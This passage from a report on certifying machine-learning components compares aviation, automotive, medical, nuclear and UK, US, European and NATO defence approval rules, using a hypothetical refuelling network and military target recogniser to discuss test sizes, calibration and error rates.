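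The FAA began to examine machine learning around 2021 or 2022 and published a roadmap in 2024 after a series of meetings with industry. The agency prefers to use existing safety processes wherever they work. If an application raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant record it in an issue paper, along with an agreed way to show that the product meets the regulations.

Collins Aerospace used this route for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional program for this needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The company chose the function as a low-risk trial. The function has development assurance level D because a pilot always decides whether to follow its advice.

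Collins began with a white paper for the FAA. It described the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain. It also explained how the engineers had collected and selected the data and how they had trained the network, including the tools and settings they used. The paper gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the specific requirements of the advisory function.

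The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the same assurance requirements as any other level D component, even though it was only one part of a larger program.

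Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see the project as evidence that existing processes can certify machine learning. The project does show that an authority and a company can agree on the evidence for one network. But their agreement concerns the method of showing compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report the network's error rate, the size of its test set or the approval of a finished product.

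The case is also easier than most military ones because a conventional calculation of the best altitude can supply the right answer for as many simulated flights as the engineers want to run, with very little effort. EASA makes an exception for networks that stand in for a more accurate model, allowing all their test data to come from that model. No program can calculate where the receiver is in a photograph, or whether a vehicle under a net is a missile launcher, so someone has to establish the true answer for each image.

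ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, is another early candidate with the same advantage. It relies on a table of precalculated advice that is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the table but introduces errors. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the advice correct. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers this design as a way to certify neural networks. In principle, engineers can check a network against every entry in such a table, which they cannot do for every possible photograph.

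### Six properties of a trained model

At its meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table applies the six characteristics to the refuelling network.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means | For the refuelling network |
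|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | Distance between its boxes and the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it does over sea, and what it does over snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | How far off its boxes will be on new flights |
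| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | A range for its failure rate, or an uncertainty for each box |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | How far a box moves when noise is added |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs | Whether there are images for every roll angle |

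Separating expected error from level of confidence is useful, because a network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on a few images without warning. But because "level of confidence" is ambiguous, an applicant whose system acts on individual scores should settle its meaning in the issue paper. Otherwise the applicant might supply only a confidence interval for the failure rate, which would not help with decisions in flight.

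### Evidence about the process or about the product

The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than on how well the finished model works. The concern is reasonable, because two teams could follow every step of the W-shaped development process and still produce networks that behave very differently in glare. Flight tests in glare would reveal this difference even if the development records did not.

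Tests of the finished product can also miss errors. Suppose the people labelling the refuelling images always draw the box around only the visible part of the receiver, although the boom controller needs the whole aircraft. The same mistake appears in the training and test sets, so the network scores well by repeating it. A review of the labelling instructions could reveal the error, but adding test images labelled the same way would not. Process evidence matters even more for very low failure rates, because testing alone cannot demonstrate them.

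The dispute between EASA and the FAA is mainly about emphasis. EASA's process includes tests of the trained network, the converted network and the integrated system, and the FAA asked Collins to describe its data and training. For a target recogniser, it would make sense to require a sound process before trusting the test results, and to base the release decision on how the finished recogniser performs in the conditions where the force will use it.

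Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that because US and EU requirements differ, an applicant may have to certify the same component twice, at a cost that could make machine learning uneconomic. They want both authorities to recognise the joint standard once it is published, accept each other's findings under an existing US-EU safety agreement, and run joint pilot projects. In the meantime, they advise companies to build modular learned components that can meet the stricter authority's requirements on each point.

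Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, after several manufacturers and suppliers had applied. EASA's September 2026 paper describes its guidance, rule proposal and research but names no approved product. A military authority looking for a civil precedent can therefore draw on detailed objectives and an agreed method for one level D adviser, but has little public evidence of how a certified learned component performs in service.

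## Certification of road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear systems

Learned components already steer cars and read medical scans, and nuclear operators want to use them too. The table compares how authorities in these sectors handle four questions that also arise in defence.

| | Road vehicles | Medical devices (US) | Nuclear systems (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The manufacturer in the US, a national authority in the EU | The Food and Drug Administration | The site operator makes a case and the regulator judges it |
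| What evidence? | Hazard analysis, tests and, for automated driving, often a safety case | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | A safety case for the whole system |
| How must developers express uncertainty? | No fixed form for recognition errors | Mainly as measured performance | No agreed form |
| What if the model changes? | US makers can update it themselves; EU makers may need an extended approval | Changes in an approved plan need no new application | Operators may have to validate it again completely |

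### Road vehicles

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. For the most dangerous hazards, it gives a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone in a dark coat at dusk while all its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to drive itself.

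Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the dark coat at dusk, and change the system's design or restrict its use to deal with them. They also use road tests and simulation to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method, can suggest how many remain. If engineers drive for 10,000 hours and meet 40 triggering conditions exactly once each, they should expect to meet a new one about every 250 hours. This assumes that future driving resembles the test driving.

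ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers safety requirements for a model, its datasets, its testing and the argument that it is safe enough. UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people who interact with it. It lists topics the case must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would use ISO 26262 to analyse a broken camera and ISO 21448 to analyse a failure to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. They would use ISO/PAS 8800 to decide whether the training data included enough pedestrians in dark coats, and UL 4600 to argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. None of these standards sets a maximum calibration error, so developers have to justify their own.

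Following these standards does not by itself give a manufacturer permission to sell a car. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles before they are sold, but it can test them, investigate defects and order recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, after tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer then certifies that each car matches the approved type.

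The difference between self-certification and type approval also affects software updates. An American manufacturer can send new driving software to its cars without prior approval, but remains responsible if the software is defective. In Europe, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing updates. If an update affects something the authority approved, the manufacturer must have the approval extended. Self-certification allows faster updates, but the regulator may learn of a mistake only after it has caused crashes.

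### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change normally has to apply again, which is slow for a model that engineers could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a bounded set of future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include:

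- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The previous edition of the guidance (FDA, 2024) divided the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach that meets the law. Changes covered by an authorised plan need no new application, but *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some other changes require one.

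GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, which helps doctors plan cancer treatment, appears to be a recent example. Software of this kind outlines organs on scans so that doctors can direct radiation away from them. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) presents MIM Contour's clearance as a way for medical AI to change without its developers restarting the regulatory process.

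A plan for software that outlines organs on medical scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol might require an average overlap of at least 85% with doctors' outlines on 300 fresh scans, and no decline in overlap for any organ. If a new version passed, the manufacturer could release it to hospitals without another FDA review. The plan would not cover teaching the software to outline tumours.

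The protocol should require engineers to compare each new version with the one the FDA authorised. If it instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce the overlap from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. If the software displays confidence scores, the protocol should also require engineers to check the scores' calibration after every retraining.

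Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them. Generative AI is harder to regulate in this way because the same model can produce many kinds of output. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI that covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports this structure but wants the FDA to refine it. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely.

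### Nuclear systems

In the UK, the operator of a nuclear site must show in a safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. This means that reducing them further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the case. ONR commissioned two studies of AI from Adelard, a safety consultancy, which delivered the final versions in March 2026.

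For conventional software, operators must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent checks support the result. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why both are difficult for AI. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and independent testers can usually examine only a model's inputs and outputs. A model that is right on two similar inputs may still be wrong on one that lies between them. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software.

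Adelard also advises operators not to rely on a model's confidence scores in operation, treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. The scores usually come from the same model as the answers, so they may fail for the same reasons. The advice is too strict where engineers have tested the scores' calibration, but more convincing in new conditions, where scores often stay high as accuracy falls. One compromise would be to let a low score stop an action, but never let a high score replace another safeguard. An overconfident score would then do little harm, unless it made operators less careful.

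Nuclear engineers often deal with uncertainty by using deliberately pessimistic values. This is difficult with AI because the engineers may not know how pessimistic its output is. Operations Engineer reports that participants in a 2023 UK trial thought it would be difficult or even impossible to determine a system's overall uncertainty precisely. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an international project that still lists uncertainty standards as a topic for consideration.

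Adelard therefore expects operators to justify the whole system instead of relying on the model. They can argue that:

- wrong outputs do no harm, for example because the model can only adjust a setting within a safe range
- another component or a person will catch dangerous errors
- the model prevents greater risks than it creates, for example by guiding a robot so that a worker avoids radiation.

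To justify using AI, the operator must show both that the model's output stays within a safe range and that the model is more useful than a conventional alternative. The safe range alone is not enough, because a random number generator could stay within it too.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes grading each system by its autonomy, the consequences of failure and whether anyone would notice the failure. The table shows how it combines the last two.

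| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Failures are undetectable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

The grades leave out how often failures occur, because this can be hard to estimate for AI, so an operator would still need other evidence that a system is safe enough.

Adelard wants the industry to start with systems that pose little safety risk, such as those that predict when equipment needs maintenance. It would then move to safety-related systems that can be contained by monitors or hard limits, such as an AI function that shuts down a plant and has a conventional backup. Systems whose errors are harder to detect would follow, if the consequences are tolerable. An example is an autonomous machine that has a safe state and a simpler model that can veto its decisions.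 Safety-critical uses would come last, with tight restrictions and a demonstration that the benefits justify the risk.

The accompanying research programme has three overlapping phases. The first, lasting one to two years, would identify gaps in methods and regulation. The second, over one to five years, would support the first systems with modest reliability requirements. The third, over three to ten years, would cover more complex systems, including some in control rooms. Adelard thinks the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase.

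Retraining could slow this plan down. Adelard warns that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter a model, so any change to the training process will probably require complete revalidation. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), however, recommends a proportionate assessment, because not every change needs complete revalidation. A new display, for example, might need only a check that operators still understand the output. Engineers who retrain the model would still need strong evidence before leaving out any of the original tests.

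ONR based its findings on a seven-month project with regulators and companies, including the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and Rolls-Royce Submarines. The participants examined two uses of supervised learning for image analysis and found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and approval would depend on the detailed design of each system. The participants also found that defect detectors may lack training examples because good manufacturing produces few defects. Developers of military target-recognition systems have a similar problem with images of rare targets.

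### What could carry over to defence

A military authority could use ISO 21448's search for triggering conditions, since a recogniser can work as designed and still mistake a decoy for a tank. But Good–Turing estimation would be a poor guide to how many decoys remain unknown, because an opponent can invent new ones. A separate team could act as the opponent and try to invent new decoys first.

Considering whether anyone would notice a failure, as Adelard does, would also improve military risk assessment. De Cacqueray and colleagues gave their hypothetical target recogniser the least demanding aviation grade, partly because a person reviews its output. But if it labels an ambulance in a blurred image as a missile launcher, the operator may not notice the error. By analogy with Adelard's table, a serious error that is hard to detect would make the system high-risk. Adelard grades advisory systems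 as low-risk for autonomy, but warns that they can still be dangerous if they mislead people making critical decisions.

Pre-approved changes would suit forces that need to update software quickly. An authority could approve a plan for retraining a recogniser on new decoys, but require a new application before engineers add a target class or lower the threshold for action. Each new version would have to do at least as well as the authorised one on an archive of old images, and keep its scores calibrated near the threshold. Engineers would also test it on new images of the decoy. If it made no mistakes on 29 independent images, they could show with 95% confidence that its error rate on that decoy is below 10%. With only ten such images, they could show only that the rate is below about 26%, and the plan might then allow the new version to advise an operator but not to act by itself.

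The authority would be approving the tests and limits without knowing how the next model will behave, so retraining would still be unpredictable. The force would also have to keep the test images secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise an opponent could design decoys that the tests do not cover, and developers could gradually fit the model to the tests.

Monitoring in service is harder to transfer to small defence fleets. A million cars, each driving 30 miles a day, would take about nine days to cover the 275 million miles in Zhao and colleagues' classical test. Fifty drones, each flying two hours a week, would take about 30 weeks to collect 3,000 hours, enough to show a failure rate below one per 1,000 hours if none failed. Engineers might retrain the model several times during those weeks.

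Civil regulators can also learn about failures from crash reports, hospitals and the public. A military force may be unable to visit the site of a strike, and it may classify what it finds. American-style self-certification relies heavily on outsiders finding mistakes after release, so it would be risky in defence. Giving an independent authority access to classified logs would help, but the logs would still not record what many targets actually were.

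## Approval in defence

In defence, the authority that approves a system usually belongs to the ministry that wants to use it. Military rules therefore have to specify both who may accept a risk and what evidence that person needs. The main British and American rules require stronger evidence for greater risks, but they do not set a figure for how confident the authority must be.

### The United Kingdom

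Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is the British policy on military AI. Its mandatory part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers everything from target recognisers to language models for personnel work. It requires developers to define performance targets and demonstrate that their systems meet them, to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It also recommends as good practice, but does not require, that developers design models to provide measures of uncertainty that users can understand.

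The policy leaves the choice of confidence level to the people who own the risk. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need 2,302 failure-free trials for 90% confidence, 2,995 for 95% and 4,603 for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% doubles the number of trials, so the applicant and the authority should agree on the level before the trials begin. For certified aircraft, they can do this in a Military Certification Review Item, which the applicant raises and the Military Aviation Authority agrees.

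Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout a system's life. If conditions change so fast that much remains uncertain, they must understand that uncertainty and explain the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. Projects also need approval for their ethical risks. The most serious risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and lesser ones stay within the organisation concerned, such as the Royal Air Force.

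The ministry bases these ratings on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the controls work as intended. This can lower the rating too early. Suppose a recogniser would be a critical risk by itself but only a moderate one if operators catch its mistakes. The project would then avoid the most senior review, even if nobody had tested whether operators catch them. It would be safer to let a control lower the rating only after tests have shown how well it works.

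JSP 936 also allows developers to argue that a component is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. An overall comparison is a sensible starting point, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose analysts misidentify 4% of military vehicles and 1% of ambulances, while a recogniser misidentifies 2% of military vehicles and 10% of ambulances. If one vehicle in 20 is an ambulance, the recogniser has a lower overall error rate than the analysts (2.4% compared with 3.85%), even though it misidentifies ambulances ten times as often.

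The Military Aviation Authority's notice of October 2025 applies the policy to software that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The notice is guidance, so applicants can propose other methods. The authority wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any estimate of risk. If the developers of the refuelling network claimed 1 failure in 1,000 approaches, they would also have to explain, for example, that half the evidence came from synthetic images and that the real rate could be several times higher.

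The authority recommends training early systems on large, high-quality datasets and then keeping the model fixed. A safety-related system that keeps adapting in use would be much harder to certify. The authority also recommends bounding the system's behaviour with safety monitors built by traditional engineering methods. For drones outside the certification system, it suggests compensating with manual overrides, kill switches or limits on operations. It matches its scrutiny of these drones to the danger they pose to people, so a drone flying over an empty range needs less evidence than the same drone flying over a town.

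### Difficulties in applying JSP 936

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Cockburn and Farrow examined how hard JSP 936 is to apply. In a structured interpretive review, they analysed the text of its requirements and grouped the difficulties by theme. They found eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how to manage evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics. They consider JSP 936 a sound foundation for governance but conclude that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises the results.

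A review like this can show where instructions are incomplete, but not how often this causes problems in real projects. The ministry largely agrees with the findings. It describes JSP 936 as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre later added a handbook that explains how to manage risks at each stage of an AI system's life.

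Contracts are another weak point. JSP 936 requires users to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that this duty has not yet led to concrete contract terms. The paper warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service because its surroundings or the enemy's behaviour has changed. The ministry needs a recogniser's logs to check whether its scores are still calibrated, and may also need the training data to correct them. If the contract provides neither, the ministry has to rely on the supplier.

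### The United States

Three American documents matter most for a learned component in a weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy on autonomous weapons. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 standard, covers the safety of military systems in general.

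| | What it requires about confidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests showing that the weapon works as intended, with no set confidence level | For weapons that need senior review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Manual 5000.101 | Results on data withheld from developers, including unfamiliar inputs | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions for systems under that office's oversight |
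| MIL-STD-882E | A severity and probability for each hazard; for software, a required level of rigour | An official whose seniority depends on the remaining risk |

The directive may be about to change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates it to November 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since. The January 2023 text applies until a new version takes effect.

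Under that text, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets a person has selected generally do not need this review, even if that person relied on a learned recogniser.

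Manual 5000.101 contains the most detailed rules on data. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second and measure its abilities on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth dataset to themselves. It must represent real operations, share no examples with the other three, and include inputs unlike the training data. The testers should also enlarge it over time. This is good protection against developers who fit a model to its test, deliberately or not.

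The testers should report error rates for familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, because a combined rate would not show the rate for either group. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures to use, but not calibration. It uses "confidence" between the user and the system to mean the user's trust, including the ability to interpret the system's decisions.

The manual also requires live-fire tests to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model, and requires testers to support timely detection of changes in the incoming data. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning because test procedures for them are not yet mature.

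MIL-STD-882E deals with software differently, on the grounds that the probability of a single software function failing is too difficult to estimate. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has, and the result determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. This avoids false precision, but a project would still need to set a limit on a recogniser's error rate.

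### The argument over faster fielding

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. The manual's requirements remained, but fewer people were left to examine test plans and question results. The smaller staff makes it more likely that weak evidence will pass unnoticed, though it does not prove that any particular system received a worse test.

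The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including some on testing and certification. The law still requires operational tests of major weapons programmes before full production. Many of the models the strategy aims to deploy are generative, so Manual 5000.101 does not cover them. Thirty days may be enough to test a language model on thousands of written questions, but not to find out how officers use its answers in an operation.

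Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) accepts that traditional tests can be insufficient for AI, but argues that the Pentagon must field it faster to remain competitive. It proposes combining reviews of safety, security, law and performance, which separate groups often carry out. Speed matters for counter-drone weapons because drones are already attacking troops. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected memo in November 2026 intended to reform the lengthy approval process for such weapons.

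Senator Ruben Gallego opposes savings from weaker tests. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American and allied forces, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing. He also warned that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) adds that static test accuracy is not enough for AI, because its performance can change with the operational context.

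Both sides need to know the weapon's error rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a single drone attacks a base twice a month. The existing defences miss 20% of these drones, and a new automatic gun would miss 5%. Delaying the gun for six more months of testing would let through about two more drones (12 × 0.15 = 1.8). But friendly aircraft pass the base 500 times a month. If the gun is deployed now and wrongly fires on 1 in 1,000 passes, it will fire at about three friendly aircraft in those six months. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, it will probably fire at none. Without testing, nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

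The base could install the gun at once but require an operator to identify each target and fire, while the gun's software records what it would have done by itself. This would give the base some of the extra protection immediately. After six months, a record of 3,000 friendly passes would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the gun's rate of wrongful firing is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the software made no mistakes and the passes were independent. The case for speed is therefore strongest when a delay comes from separate offices reviewing the same papers in turn, and weakest when it comes from trials that would reveal an unknown error rate.

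### Europe and NATO

EASA's rules exclude military aircraft, so each European country regulates its own. The European Defence Agency (EDA) set up a forum of national authorities to harmonise their requirements. As de Cacqueray and colleagues explain, it also produced common airworthiness criteria that draw on existing civil and military standards. National authorities can choose from these criteria when they approve a new aircraft. A tanker with the refuelling network might still need separate approval in each country that flies it, but the authorities could assess it using criteria from the same set.

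A European Defence Agency working group published a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in 2025. It identifies relevant regulations, sets out key requirements for trusted military AI and recommends research. It is meant to prepare for future standards, so a supplier cannot yet use it to demonstrate compliance. An annex, *AI Use Cases for Defence*, calls for operators to have a clear, interpretable view of a system's status. This requirement is a reason to display uncertainty, but it does not specify how.

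Reliability is one of NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI. It requires each AI application to have an explicit, well-defined use and to be tested and assured within that use throughout its life. NATO relies on its own or national certification procedures for this. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2024 that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The principle usefully ties evidence to a stated use, but it sets no error rate or level of confidence.

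### Two Airbus examples

De Cacqueray and colleagues apply these general requirements to the hypothetical refuelling network and target recogniser. For each, they specify a training set, a validation set and three test sets: one for how well the model handles new images, one for its robustness and one for its uncertainty estimates. No image may appear in more than one set.

| | Refuelling network | Target recogniser |
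|---|---|---|
| Development assurance level | D, with effects no worse than minor | E, with no safety effect |
| Images in the uncertainty test set with nothing to find | 10% | 16% |
| Conditions, in equal shares | Four kinds of lighting | Three times of day; five environments |
| Images with decoys | None specified | 10%, or 40% in the robustness test set |

A separate uncertainty set is a good idea because engineers who adjust confidence scores on some images need different images to check the result. However, the example requirements include no pass mark for it, and the performance targets are for average precision, which does not measure calibration.

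A pass mark for the refuelling network could require that at least 97% of outputs scored above 0.98 are right in each kind of lighting. A test of 99 independent outputs with no errors would show this at 95% confidence. But a network that is right 98% of the time, and so meets the requirement, would have only a 14% chance of passing. To give it an 80% chance of passing a test that allows some errors, engineers would need about 1,600 high-scoring outputs in each kind of lighting. They would probably need to use synthetic images, since de Cacqueray and colleagues say that the existing real ones cannot cover the network's operating conditions.

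The uncertainty set for refuelling has the same prescribed mix of aircraft and lighting as the training set. Engineers can therefore use it to check whether confidence scores are calibrated in familiar conditions, but not whether the scores fall in unfamiliar ones. The robustness requirements cover unusual clouds and a boom that hides the receiver partly or entirely. If the receiver is completely hidden, the network cannot locate it from the image, and a bounding box with a high confidence score would be dangerous. Engineers should measure confidence on the robustness images too.

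The target recogniser has a different problem, which is the mix of images. In its uncertainty set, 84% of the images contain a target. Suppose the recogniser gives a 95% probability that an image contains one, and that probability is correct for the test set. If only one image in a hundred contains a target in service, Elkan's correction for base rates reduces the probability to about 3.5%. The balanced set is useful for training, but an authority needs results that reflect how often the drone will see a target.

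The shares also leave few images for difficult combinations. If the uncertainty set has 10,000 images and the conditions are independent, about 67 show decoys in snow at night. Even if the recogniser made no mistakes on those 67, its error rate could be as high as 4.4% at 95% confidence. Only about eight of them would show weapon systems and no other type of target, and even if the recogniser identified all eight correctly, its error rate on such images could be as high as 31% at the same confidence. The requirements do not guarantee even these eight, because they fix the share of each condition separately and so would allow all the decoys to appear in daylight.

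The example also shows how a condition can disappear between documents. The system requirements list desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests. The more detailed requirements for the recogniser list snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities. A dataset could therefore satisfy every detailed requirement without a single picture of desert, where the drone has to operate. The development process includes a review to check that the two levels agree, which should catch this kind of mistake.

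### Secrecy and decoys

That review cannot catch a condition that the customer has kept secret, because both levels of requirements would omit it and still be consistent. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in training the model and filling gaps with synthetic data. The customer's help is more useful than synthetic data, because a developer cannot simulate a condition it does not know about.

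The American practice of withholding a test set could also help. A force could build a small set from its secret missions and run the finished recogniser on it. If the recogniser fails on 20% of images from a secret condition, 14 independent images have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. However, the developer might not be able to correct the problem without learning more about the mission. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, so sharing those images for training would also limit who could work on the model.

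Decoys undermine the operational design domain in another way, because the opponent decides how many there are and what they look like. Suppose the recogniser is wrong on 2% of images without decoys and 30% of images with them. Its error rate is 4.8% on a test set in which 10% of the images contain decoys and 13.2% on one with 40%. In service, it could approach 30% if the opponent puts decoys everywhere, and a new type of decoy could push it higher. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence software, warns that such differences between field tests and service can undermine assurance arguments based only on testing.

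The example requirement that the recogniser must be "robust against decoys which mimic real targets" therefore needs more detail before anyone can test it. A workable version would list the decoys, give a maximum error rate for each and state the date of the latest intelligence about them. The approval could then expire when intelligence officers report a new type of decoy. The requirement would also have to specify what the system does if an opponent uses infrared jammers. An opponent can switch the recogniser off at will if it stops working whenever an image looks unfamiliar, but may be able to make it fail if it keeps working. JSP 936 tells developers to consider this choice carefully, but the right choice depends on the mission.

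De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest updating models more often than civil aviation does, and possibly letting them learn in service, to keep up with new decoys. Learning in service conflicts with the Military Aviation Authority's advice to keep models fixed. Retraining on the ground fits both positions better, because engineers can test each new version before it flies. JSP 936 requires those tests to cover existing abilities as well as new ones, since a model trained to recognise a new decoy may lose its ability to recognise a tank it could identify before.

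### When a person makes the decision

The target recogniser is rated level E because a person acts on its output. Conventional airborne software at level E does not have to meet any of the usual assurance objectives. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend the full process anyway, but a project that is late or over budget could drop a recommendation more easily than a requirement.

Other people, such as the lawyers and commanders who examine how a force selects targets, may still review the recogniser. The danger is that each reviewer assumes somebody else has checked the error rate. In the United States, the same human operator's presence could also exempt the weapon from senior review under Directive 3000.09. This would remove two layers of scrutiny, although neither exemption depends on how well the operator detects mistakes.

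The operator would have to catch almost every error to justify this. Suppose the recogniser is wrong in 1 of 100 alerts and the force will tolerate one wrongful strike per 100,000 alerts. The operator must then catch 99.9% of the errors. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, testers would have to insert 2,995 wrong alerts into realistic exercises and see the operators catch them all. The West Point cadets switched to wrong answers at a rate of about 8%, roughly 80 times what this force could permit, although their task was artificial and they had little training for it.

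LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL)*, an article about AI security in defence, gives the usual reason for keeping a person involved, which is that someone must be responsible if the AI makes a wrong decision. That is a good reason, but making someone responsible for a mistaken strike does not make the strike less likely.

Some existing rules treat an AI's advice as a source of risk. JSP 936 recommends that developers identify an operator's other sources of information, estimate how strongly the AI influences the decision, and include that influence in the risk analysis for the whole system. The influence of a recogniser's label is almost total when it is the operator's only evidence about a blurred vehicle, but may be small when the operator also has radar, a recent photograph and a report from the ground.

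MIL-STD-882E has a category for software that gives operators safety-related information but controls nothing. If such software could contribute to a death, it falls into the third of five levels of rigour. Engineers must then analyse its requirements and architecture and carry out thorough safety tests. The standard covers unintended harm, so it would apply to a strike on the wrong people only if the force counted that as unintended harm. The recogniser would then need safety analysis even though a person reads its output.

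An authority could go further and first grade the recogniser as if its label led directly to a strike. Developers could then earn a lower grade by showing how often operators catch its mistakes under realistic time pressure, including mistakes with high confidence scores. The authority could count a tenfold reduction in risk if operators caught 90% of the mistakes, but would count no reduction if nobody had tested them.
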